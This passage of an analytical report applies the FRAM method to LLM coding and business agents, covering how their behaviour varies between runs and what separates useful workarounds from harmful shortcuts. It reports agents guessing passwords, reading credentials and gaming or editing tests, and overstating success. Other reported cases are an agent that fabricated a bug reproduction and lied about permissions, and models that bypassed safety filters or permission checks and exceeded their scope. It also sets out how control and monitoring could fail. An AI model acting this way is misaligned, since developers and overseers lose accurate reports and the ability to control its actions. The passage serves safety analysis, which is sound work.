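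When nothing changes, agents still vary a good deal in the steps they take, and often less in their results. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025) gave another calculator agent 50 inputs five times each. On purely mathematical inputs, its steps varied between runs with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 63%, but its accuracy did not vary. When the problems were in ordinary language, accuracy varied by 19%. The time per run, which is part of the Output in FRAM, varied by about 45% for both kinds of input.

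*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looks more closely at which parts of the path vary. Six models from 2024 and 2025 performed 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference came from the model or its serving infrastructure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the details the agent passed to them, such as search terms and dates. When the request was ambiguous, the similarity of the details fell to 0.52. In FRAM terms, an imprecise Output from the person who writes the request increases the variability of the agent's function, even though the agent gets the same words each time.

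Agents tend to make more errors on questions where their sequence of actions varies between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents built on four models answer 200 questions by searching and reading documents, running each model ten times per question. On average, the agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. They were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both inconsistency and error. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association remained for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four.

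Consistency does not guarantee a good result, however. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% were on questions where its path hardly varied. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model, because repeating a run does not correct a mistake that the agent makes every time. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in agents working through entire tasks with tools. Pairs of failed runs were less alike than pairs of successful ones but still had much in common, and some agents repeated a plan that kept failing. An analyst who sees the same behaviour in every run may therefore be looking at either a sound routine or a persistent error.

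Recent models are more consistent, but their answers still vary somewhat between runs. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents three times on each of 226 questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20, and mixed on 13. Of its 76 wrong answers, 60 came from the questions it always got wrong. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100 questions, so an analyst cannot apply one model's figure for random variation to another.

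Models' answers vary even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

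Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks. The questions involved no tools. The consistency score combines repetition with changes to the question, so it is a good measure of whether someone can rely on a model but doesn't isolate random variation. In a FRAM analysis, a function that succeeds 97% of the time in a demonstration may still be an unreliable source of a precise Output, especially if several later functions depend on it.

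### Changing one condition

Once the analyst knows how much the behaviour varies by itself, the next question is how much more it varies when a condition changes. Let Y be 1 if the agent runs the full test suite and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be the condition, either ample time or a deadline. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

The first part is the average variance within each condition. The second is the variance between the averages of the conditions.

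In an invented experiment, the agent runs the full suite in 18 of 20 runs with ample time (a rate of 0.9) and in 6 of 20 runs under a deadline (0.3). A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 with ample time and 0.21 under the deadline, so the average variance within conditions is 0.15. The overall rate is 0.6 and each condition's rate differs from it by 0.3, so the variance between conditions is 0.3² = 0.09. The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

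Two batches of 20 runs would differ slightly by chance even if the deadline had no effect. With an overall rate of 0.6, this chance difference would add about 0.006 to the second part on average. That is far less than 0.09, so the agent's behaviour clearly depends on the deadline.

How the variance divides within and between conditions also depends on how often each condition occurs. If only one session in ten had a deadline, the same two rates would give about 0.10 within conditions and 0.03 between them. An analyst should therefore report the rates as well as the variances. The 0.15 may also include some adjustment. If the agent skipped tests whenever the test server was slow, and nobody recorded the server's speed, the 0.15 would include that response.

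The 0.09 shows that the agent's behavior changes with the deadline, but not whether the change has a purpose. Squaring removes the direction of the difference, so an agent that ran the full suite more often under a deadline could produce the same figure. A pump that delivers less in cold weather also varies between conditions, but it isn't adjusting to anything. An agent might skip tests to save time, or because the deadline message displaced an earlier instruction to run them.

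The second step can easily mislead, because a condition often reaches an agent as a sentence in its instructions, and any extra sentence may change what the agent does. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in 5,835 runs in which two small open models repaired faulty programs. The budget was a limit on tokens, and the main comparison had 544 runs per condition. The agent repaired 53.5% of the programs when the limit was enforced without its knowledge, 57.9% when the instructions stated the limit, and 60.7% when an unrelated sentence of similar length replaced the budget statement. Compared with this placebo, stating the budget made no clear difference.

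The analyst also has to choose a Y that the agent controls. Enforcing the limit reduced the share of repaired programs from 73.5% to 53.5%, but the system stopped 253 of the 544 runs when they reached the limit, which could have caused the drop without any adjustment by the agent. Better evidence comes from the runs in which the instructions stated a budget of 1,532 tokens that nobody enforced. In 121 of these 544 runs the agent continued until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 when the instructions mentioned no budget, so any economising by the agent had a small effect.

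A third problem is that the agent may not be able to perceive the condition. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, on a simulated clock that ran at the speed of human speech. Agents built on GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message also stated the time left. When the limit was a number of turns, which they could count, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. Much of the difficulty was that the agents couldn't tell how much time was left, which an analyst who saw only the 4% might mistake for an inability to adapt to a deadline.

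When several conditions change at once, it is hard to tell which one agents are responding to. In the simulated online marketplaces of *BazaarBench* (2026), agents committed to 1,921 deals under deadline pressure and 1,457 without it. The agents without the deadline were also not told to meet the trading targets, as the others apparently were, so the extra deals may be a response to the targets.

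### Do agents keep the same strategy whatever the task?

One large study suggests that coding agents hardly adjust. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents tried to fix the same 500 software bugs. They measured how long an agent read the code before its first edit, how much of its first ten steps it spent editing, and what share of its total steps went into testing. They then compared six representative agents on small and large fixes.

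Behavior varied widely between agents but hardly at all between tasks. An agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while one using Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. Whether the fix was small or large, the stronger agents spent 35–37% of their steps on testing and the weaker ones 12–19%. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy whatever the task demands.

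The study's conclusion is stronger than this comparison supports. The size of a fix is a poor measure of how hard a task is. In the same study, 12 bugs needed at most ten changed lines, but none of the agents could fix them. An agent also can't see the size of the fix when it starts. The agents did respond to difficulty in one respect, because all 19 took more steps on the bugs that fewer agents fixed. An agent could also react to every failed test and still spend the same share of its steps on testing overall.

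Each agent also attempted each bug only once, so the data contain no measure of random variation. The models are at least a year old. The study does establish that agents have fairly stable habits in how they begin a task and divide their effort, and that these habits differ from agent to agent. An analyst can record them in the agent's profile. Testing whether the agent adjusts to a deadline or a blocked route requires an experiment that changes those conditions.

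### Serving the goal, and going back

The third step compares the behaviour with a goal, which the analyst can take from the FRAM model by looking at what the downstream functions need from the Output. Skipping slow tests under a deadline serves the goal if it gets the reviewer a usable change that would otherwise have arrived too late. The analyst can test this by instructing the agent to run the full test suite in some of the deadline runs, then comparing when the changes arrive and how many defects they contain.

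Experimenters can also remove the benefit of the shortcut, for example by using a full test suite that takes only ten seconds, so that skipping it saves almost no time. An agent that is responding to a shortage of time should then run the suite even under a deadline. If it still skips the tests, it is probably responding to the mention of a deadline.

Some responses to pressure are just deterioration. In the travel-planning tasks in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents kept producing itineraries that looked feasible, but more of these failed to meet the user's explicit requirements when the task was longer or the tools returned unreliable results. The effect is systematic, so it passes the second step, but a plan that fails those requirements does not serve the user's goal. Unless there is evidence of a useful trade-off, an analyst should record the effect as external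 variability, like the pump's response to cold.

The negotiating agents come closer to adjustment. When they could see the time left, they made much the same offers but accepted offers far more often, and their agreements were worth about as much as those made without seeing the time. This served their goal of closing a deal. But Sehgal and colleagues kept each negotiation in one condition throughout, as Nabi and colleagues did with each repair, so neither experiment shows whether the behaviour reverses when the condition changes back.

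To test for reversal, the analyst has to remove the pressure during a run, for example by telling the agent that the release has moved to next week, and then see whether it returns to the tests it skipped. Starting a new run with ample time only repeats the first step, because an agent with no memory of the deadline has no adjustment to reverse. Other runs should get an unrelated message at the same point, for the same reason that Nabi and colleagues needed a placebo.

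An agent may fail to go back because it recorded the testing as finished in its earlier notes, or because the old deadline is still in its context. If its memory lasts between sessions, it may repeat the shortcut in next week's work, even though the condition that justified it no longer holds.

Neither half of the third step is enough on its own. The pump also recovers when the weather gets warmer, and a random change can happen to be useful. A change that doesn't reverse may still be an adjustment. An agent may be right to keep avoiding a server it has learned is unreliable, and it can't restore a file it has permanently deleted. In those cases the analyst has to check whether the continued behaviour still serves the goal.

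### Can something that predicts tokens have a purpose?

A sceptic may object that the test is misconceived. A language model learns to predict tokens, and in much of its training text, people in a hurry skip tests. On this view, an agent that skips tests under a deadline is continuing that pattern. It wants nothing, so it cannot be adjusting its work to achieve something.

The usual reply is that FRAM needs only a behavioural criterion for adjustment. A FRAM function does not specify how the work gets done, and its goal belongs to the activity the analyst is modelling. An analyst can therefore establish that a change in behaviour responds to a condition and serves that goal without deciding whether the performer has wishes or intentions. Token prediction describes how the agent produces its behaviour, and a deadline can influence that behaviour by changing the predictions.

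This criterion is easy to meet. Even a thermostat meets it, because it turns the heating on when the room is cold, keeps the room comfortable, and turns the heating off when the room is warm. Its meeting the criterion does little harm in a FRAM model, because the designers specified the response and the analyst knows it in advance. With a language-model agent, nobody has written down which conditions it will respond to or how, so the analyst has to find out by experiment.

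The reply also leaves out intention. In Hollnagel's account of why success and failure have the same source, people act intending to bring about an acceptable outcome. Knowing a nurse's intention helps a colleague predict what the nurse will do in a situation new to both of them. An agent that has learned a pattern from text may serve the goal in familiar conditions but continue the pattern where it no longer makes sense, for example by skipping a test suite that takes only ten seconds.

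An analyst can therefore still call a change of behaviour an adjustment, but the objection is a good reason to limit the claim to conditions similar to those in the experiment. For example, an agent that adjusts sensibly to a deadline may still respond badly to a missing permission.

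## Recognising useful improvisation and harmful shortcuts

A workaround is a departure from the prescribed way of reaching a goal, made because that way is blocked or takes too much time or effort. An agent that skips slow tests before a release, for example, may be adjusting to the deadline and still do harm. Furniss and colleagues did not sort the nurses' departures from procedure into useful and harmful ones, but an analyst who has to recommend which variability to damp and which to strengthen must judge individual workarounds.

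### Efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel attributes many of people's departures from procedure to what he calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Thoroughness means acting only when confident that the conditions for success are in place and that the action will have no unwanted side effects. Efficiency means reaching the goal with as little time and effort as possible. People seldom have the resources for both, so they check less when work piles up and more when safety is the main concern.

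People usually have a reason for checking less: it looks fine, it is normally all right, or someone else will check it later. Nurses who only briefly confirm an experienced colleague's low-risk infusion give up some thoroughness to have more time for dangerous drugs, and this nearly always does no harm. But if the colleague has made a mistake, a nurse who checks this briefly will miss it, and an investigator may then call the brief check a violation although the nurse did nothing unusual.

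### What takes the place of time pressure

An agent has no other patients waiting, so something else must make the shorter route attractive, most likely its training. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and they often reward code that passes a task's tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this training to complete tasks is why agents keep trying when they should stop. This is an interpretation, because the experiments did not vary the training.

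Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that some training environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing credentials such as passwords. The habit spread to other environments in which the model operated a computer. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. An agent trained this way may guess a password even when it has everything it needs, so an analyst who looks only at conditions during the task may not find the cause.

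Tests also create pressure when developers use them as a substitute for the goal. If a developer accepts any change that passes, the agent gains nothing from the extra steps that further care requires.

A limit on steps or tokens looks most like a deadline, but the evidence that agents economise in response is weak. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, stating a token budget made no clear difference to the repairs. Chen and colleagues found that blocked agents often used up their steps on attempts that could not succeed.

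### Twelve ways to block a coding agent

Chen and colleagues built the ImpasseBench benchmark from 102 software repair tasks in ten Python projects. They took tasks that an agent could solve and added one of twelve blockers to the environment. The right response depends on what work is still possible.

| Kind of blocker | Blockers | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not change; missing package; early loss of the sandbox | Try the permitted remedies, then report what outside help is needed |
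| Limit on checking | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; loss of the sandbox after an edit | Save useful changes and state what remains unchecked |
| Temporary fault | One failed call to Git, the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again and carry on |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check the behaviour and report the mismatch |

Eight models attempted these tasks and unblocked versions of them, once with basic tools and once with an additional tool for handing the problem to a human. This produced 19,371 runs, or trajectories, each limited to 80 steps. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could end a run honestly by submitting its work as unverified.

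To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, Chen and colleagues marked the step at which it had seen enough evidence of the blocker. For each blocker they wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that listed the necessary evidence, and a program compared the card with the agent's commands and their results. For example, when the agent was not allowed to change the source code, it had to have an edit refused and also either see who owned the files or try to change the permissions and be refused. For a missing package, it had to try to install or download the package and fail. For a lost sandbox, it had to see three connection errors in a row, because a temporary fault would have cleared after two.

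The point of sufficient evidence is the first step at which the agent has met all the requirements. The agent then has good grounds to stop trying to remove a persistent barrier, although a remedy may still exist. Temporary faults have no such point because the agent should try again.

### What the blocked agents did

With only the basic tools, agents facing a persistent barrier had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, typically after seven or eight steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and in 33.5% of runs they continued until they reached the limit.

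Chen and colleagues also counted five kinds of undesired request: guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, removing checks from existing tests, marking existing tests to be skipped, and replacing the code under test with other code. At least one appeared in 3.8% of the runs with a persistent barrier, counting requests that the system refused. Nearly all involved credentials. All of them came after the point of sufficient evidence, which is partly to be expected because most of a long run comes after that point.

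The averages hide large differences between models. The table covers the six persistent barriers, with 543 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Reached the limit, without → with the handover tool | Undesired request, without → with the tool | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% |
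| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% |

Persistence and undesired requests don't always go together. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually ran out of steps but rarely tried anything forbidden, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped by itself but still made an undesired request in about one in 25 runs. An analyst therefore needs to record both behaviours in an agent's profile.

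The agents that ran out of steps kept trying, although they saved nothing and learned little from further attempts. A strong tendency to complete the task explains this behaviour better than a tendency to save effort. The agents were therefore not making Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which, for example, a nurse shortens a check to save time for something else.

Chen and colleagues also describe agents that claimed success without support, but their main experiment does not establish how often this happened. Agents marked their work as verified in 5,674 runs. An audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an AI reviewer found unsupported claims in 22 of 510 blocked runs (about 4%).

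### A way to hand over the problem

Adding the handover tool, with instructions to use it for persistent problems, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 33.5% to 6.6% and the share with an undesired request from 3.8% to 0.7%. Once agents had enough evidence, they made about 17 further calls on average, down from 39. Agents could already report unfinished work honestly without the tool, so it probably helped by making clear that asking for help was an acceptable way to finish. Shorter runs also leave fewer opportunities for undesired requests, so the agents may not have become more cautious at each step.

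The tool occasionally led agents to give up too soon. In 10 of 816 runs with the temporary sandbox fault, they handed over the task without changing any code, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents improvised usefully in ten other runs, in which Terra or Kimi K2.5 met the same fault while using the editing tool and did the rest of the work through the command line, which they were also allowed to use. All ten runs produced a repair, and five of the repairs passed the hidden tests.

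A handover also has to give the next person enough to work with. Another language model judged 74.1% of the agents' requests for help sufficient for a person to act on. Nearly all the requests explained the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, which makes them imprecise Outputs in FRAM terms.

For some models, a tool for requesting help is not enough. Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom asked for help, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detected patterns such as a refused edit, files owned by another user, and a refused change of permissions. The monitor added a message that listed this evidence, suggested reviewing what work was still possible, and supplied a partly completed request for help. On 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs with these messages and 16.3% without them. When it asked,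 a script removed the barrier and the agent continued. The share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor only on this model. They also could not rule out that the monitor lowers the success rate on ordinary tasks. The rate was 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without it, and the difference was too uncertain to meet the standard they had set in advance.

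### When passing the tests replaces the goal

An agent that can pass the tests without doing the work appears to have succeeded, whereas a blocked agent at least receives an error message. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes several ways of gaming tests, including tampering with the program that runs them, changing the tests or their expected results, and writing code that works only for the visible tests.

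To measure this behaviour, researchers need tasks on which an honest agent must fail. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification. Any pass therefore meant the agent had disobeyed. On realistic repairs involving several files, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%.

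The rate depended on the agent's options and instructions. When GPT-5 could flag a faulty task for a human and stop, its rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's rate. Without that option, looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate to 66%.

These models are now more than a year old, and later ones still game tests at widely varying rates. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from April 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview a gaming rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions discouraged gaming. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

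In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer models on short problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more or less likely to game tests. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to tailor its code to particular tests reduced its passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks, so this model responds strongly to an explicit rule.

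The agent did not seem to game the test as a last resort. In 16 of 55 cases, it wrote code tailored to the faulty test before running any tests, and a longer series of failures did not make gaming more likely.

When Ghosh requested a final report, the agent described the tailored code in all 55 cases. Without a request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. Each run ended as soon as the code passed, and these two models had mostly written no text for the user, so the omission does not show that they meant to hide anything. But a reviewer who received only the code and a passing test result would have had no warning that the code was tailored.

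Larger programs give agents more opportunity to pass tests without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined features as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code at the 90th percentile of runs. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

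Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting the whole difference as gaming, because an agent may build every feature in good faith and still fail to make the features work together. Weaker models showed larger differences, which fits that explanation. The next function receives faulty code in either case, but the remedies differ because a rule against gaming doesn't help an agent that can't connect the parts.

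### Business rules that produce no error message

Outside programming, there may be no tests for what matters most. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), agents ran a fictional company through Odoo, software that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. A typical task was to fulfil two furniture orders within given deadlines and budgets while keeping a minimum profit margin. The agents, built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote and ran their own code. A program then checked the company's database to see whether they had followed the constraints and policies, made cost-effective choices and linked records properly.

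Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the first ten easy scenarios. As the number of decisions and constraints grew, the agents' solutions became more costly than necessary, and on the hardest scenarios they no longer satisfied the constraints.

Some failures were shortcuts in the code. One agent was told to buy only from American suppliers. The database listed the suppliers' countries, but the agent instead chose suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". Ivanov and colleagues call this a lazy heuristic. It resembles the trade-off people make to save time, since checking a name is quicker than finding the right field, but the agent was not short of time.

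In other runs the agents ignored a constraint. One scheduled separate days of leave although the policy required consecutive days. Others retrieved the rules on profit margins or delivery times and then failed to apply them. An agent that loses track of a rule has not weighed it against anything else, so an analyst should hesitate to call this a trade-off.

One failure came from a false belief. Some water-damaged circuit boards were in the ordinary warehouse, but an agent decided they must be in a refrigerator. It searched for a location that did not exist and concluded that someone had already discarded the boards.

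Whatever the result, the agents almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues trace this overconfidence to uneven feedback. A misspelt field name produces an error at once, but Odoo accepts an expensive purchase or a forbidden leave schedule without an error. An agent that has learned to treat working code as success will stop too early. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by adding feedback on business rules, and it did not measure how often each kind of failure occurred.

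### Workarounds in companies' own use

In ordinary work, agents meet far fewer barriers and contradictory tests than in these experiments. Anthropic monitors its models' use inside the company and found rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started further agents with permission checks turned off. All of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

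This figure is not comparable with the 3.8% in ImpasseBench. Anthropic's denominator includes all the responses it monitored, most of which presumably met no obstacle, whereas Chen and colleagues counted whole runs that always included a barrier. Anthropic's figure also leaves out anything the monitoring missed. The company acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, discovered some recent incidents. In one, which Anthropic rated low-severity, the model read files outside its sandbox during a partner's tests.

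In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached beyond the environment they had been given and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

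In ImpasseBench, GPT-5.6 Sol made an undesired request in 4.1% of runs with a persistent barrier. A model's rate depends on the task and what the experimenters count, so an analyst needs evidence from work similar to the activity in the FRAM model.

### Five criteria for judging a departure

Whether an agent broke a procedure is a poor guide to whether it did harm, as the nurses' early infusions show. Five questions are a better guide.

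| Criterion | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Goal served | Did the departure give later functions what they needed? | The functions that use the Output |
| Reversibility | Could someone undo it in time and at reasonable cost? | Version history, backups, effects outside the workspace |
| Authority | Had someone entitled to allow the action allowed it? | Instructions, approvals, stated limits |
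| Disclosure | Did the agent tell the people relying on the result, without being asked? | The final report, the request for help, notes on the change |
| A colleague's endorsement | Would a competent colleague with the same information have accepted it? | People who do this work |

An analyst should not combine the answers into a single score, because a good result does not make up for missing authority or for failing to report a departure. The person who set a limit may have had a reason that the agent could not see, and reviewers and later functions can adjust to a departure only if it is visible to them. Goal and reversibility, however, are matters of degree and can offset each other. For example, an edit that anyone can undo needs less certainty of benefit than deleting a customer's data.

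Having technical access to a file does not mean an agent is authorised to read it. An action can also depart from written procedure and still be fully authorised, as when a doctor gives a spoken order for a drug in an emergency.

The question about a colleague identifies departures that follow every written rule but make no sense to anyone who knows the work. Its reliability depends on the colleagues' standards, which may slip over several months as a team gets used to workarounds.

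The analyst should also judge the agent by what it had seen at the time, because knowing the outcome can make a reasonable attempt look reckless or a reckless one that succeeded look clever. The point of sufficient evidence in ImpasseBench helps with this judgement. Retrying a lost connection is sensible after the first error but pointless after the thirtieth. Guessing a password is unauthorised at any step.

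### A changed flight and a fabricated bug

The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a simulated customer-service test in which a customer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change a flight on a ticket that did not allow changes. The test's designers expected the model to refuse. Instead, it upgraded the cabin, which the airline's policy permitted, and then changed the flight.

The customer achieved their goal. The airline's goal depends on why it had the rule, but if the aim was to charge more for flexible tickets, a customer who pays for an upgrade does little damage to it. Staff could rebook or refund the ticket. Both steps were within the written policy and would appear in the booking record. As long as the customer knows the cost before agreeing, an experienced ticket agent might well suggest the same thing, so this counts as useful improvisation.

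The verdict depends on the wording of the policy. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the test scored the solution as a failure, while Anthropic praised it as creative problem-solving but acknowledged that clever ways around intended limits can be harmful elsewhere. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped using this solution. Under the new wording, the same two steps would have been unauthorised.

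The harmful case comes from Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. During everyday programming work, Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full application. The agent replied that it lacked permission, which Luu calls a lie, and offered a video from a simpler test environment. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to make the feature appear to fail.

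Luu needed the real cause of the bug and did not get it. The agent instead presented a fabrication as confirmation, which no competent colleague would accept. If Luu had believed the agent's video, the developers could have spent their time on the wrong change while the bug remained in the program. An analyst who considered only reversibility and authority might still class the episode as harmless, because the agent damaged nothing and was allowed to write test code and record a video.

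## Working through a FRAM model of a coding agent

Luu discovered the fabrication only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand. In a larger organisation, other people and programs receive an agent's code and its account of that code, and may catch a mistake or build on it. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to model this chain at a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own coding agent internally. They asked whether ordinary variability could lead to a loss of control even if every safeguard worked as designed. By loss of control they mean people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

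### Six functions and their couplings

The model has four foreground functions and two background functions. The table follows the authors' list of aspects, in plainer words.

| Function | Performer | Input | Resource and Control | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | The agent's code and explanation | Coding standards, security training | Request to the agent, approvals during the session, change submitted for review |
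| To generate and execute code changes | Agent and its runtime environment | Request, existing codebase | Computing budget, file and network access; approvals, standing instructions, permissions, sandbox settings | Code with an explanation, session logs |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks, AI reviewer, human reviewer, deployment system | Submitted change | Review requirements, settings of the automated checks, the monitor's risk score | Deployed code, updated codebase |
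| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Monitoring software and human analysts | Session logs, deployed code | Detection and logging tools; alert thresholds, escalation criteria | Risk score |
| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | | | The resources listed above |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety team, leadership, platform and security staff | | | Standing instructions, permissions, review requirements, thresholds, standards, training |

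Suppose a developer asks for a feature that exports customer records. The agent reads the existing code, asks for any approval it needs, and returns new code with an explanation. The developer submits both for review. Once the change passes, it becomes part of the codebase that the agent reads before its next task. Meanwhile, the session logs go to the monitor.

Carlucci and colleagues left out aspects that did not affect their results, including every Precondition and Time aspect. An analyst who wants to know how a release date affects the agent and the reviewer would have to add a Time aspect and a function that supplies it.

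The details come from public documents. For example, OpenAI has reported that its monitor reviews nearly all internal coding traffic with a delay of about 30 minutes, and Anthropic has reported that its staff review roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week. A language model helped the authors find couplings and suggest candidate patterns of resonance, which they acknowledge may have skewed what they considered. They discarded one pattern, in which data leaked out through side effects of the agent's work, because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The four they kept follow from the couplings, but no operational data has confirmed them yet.

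### Why variability converges on integration

In integration, the reviewer accepts or rejects a change based on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review requirements and the monitor's risk score. Other functions have as many couplings, but only this one combines all four to decide what enters the codebase.

Carlucci and colleagues derived their patterns by asking what happens when several upstream Outputs are merely acceptable at the same time. In the export example, the developer might not specify who may see the records. The agent wrongly treats a permission check as redundant and removes it, giving a plausible reason. The developer, busy with other work, approves the step without reading it. The automated tests pass because none covers that permission. Each of these is unremarkable alone, but together they leave the reviewer as the only safeguard.

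The monitor's Output, a risk score, may arrive too late to inform the reviewer's decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that takes place after a session ends, when the reviewer may have already accepted the change. The score can still prompt someone to undo the damage.

The four sources are less independent than Carlucci and colleagues say. The developer's endorsement rests partly on the agent's explanation, and the policy function shapes the other three sources. A reviewer who counts four favourable signals may therefore have much less evidence than four independent sources would provide.

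### Why the agent could not keep the stability default

The analysts overrode FRAM's default for technological functions because the agent's Output varies as much as a person's. Under the default, the modelled agent would always have delivered precise code, leaving reviewers nothing to catch. Hasty approvals and superficial reviews would then have done no harm, and none of the four patterns would have mattered.

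The agent's speed and lack of social accountability make that variability harder to contain. Suppose a developer submits four changes a week and makes a serious mistake in one of every 50, or about one every three months. An agent with the same error rate that submits 40 changes a week makes one nearly every week. After a mistake, the developer will also hear from annoyed colleagues and probably take more care, whereas an agent starting a fresh session has no memory of its last mistake.

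Carlucci and colleagues proposed extending FRAM because they had to override the default by hand, and their own model gives a further reason to extend it. They describe the AI reviewer, along with conventional tests and scanners, as relatively stable, although the reviewer is also a language model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that one model's findings from separate review sessions overlapped by only 52%. An analyst who overrides the default for the agent should also override it for the AI reviewer and for the language models in the monitor.

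It would also help to split integration into separate functions for automated checks, AI review and human review. These functions vary in different ways, and the AI reviewer's Output may influence what the human reviewer examines.

### Correlated control drift

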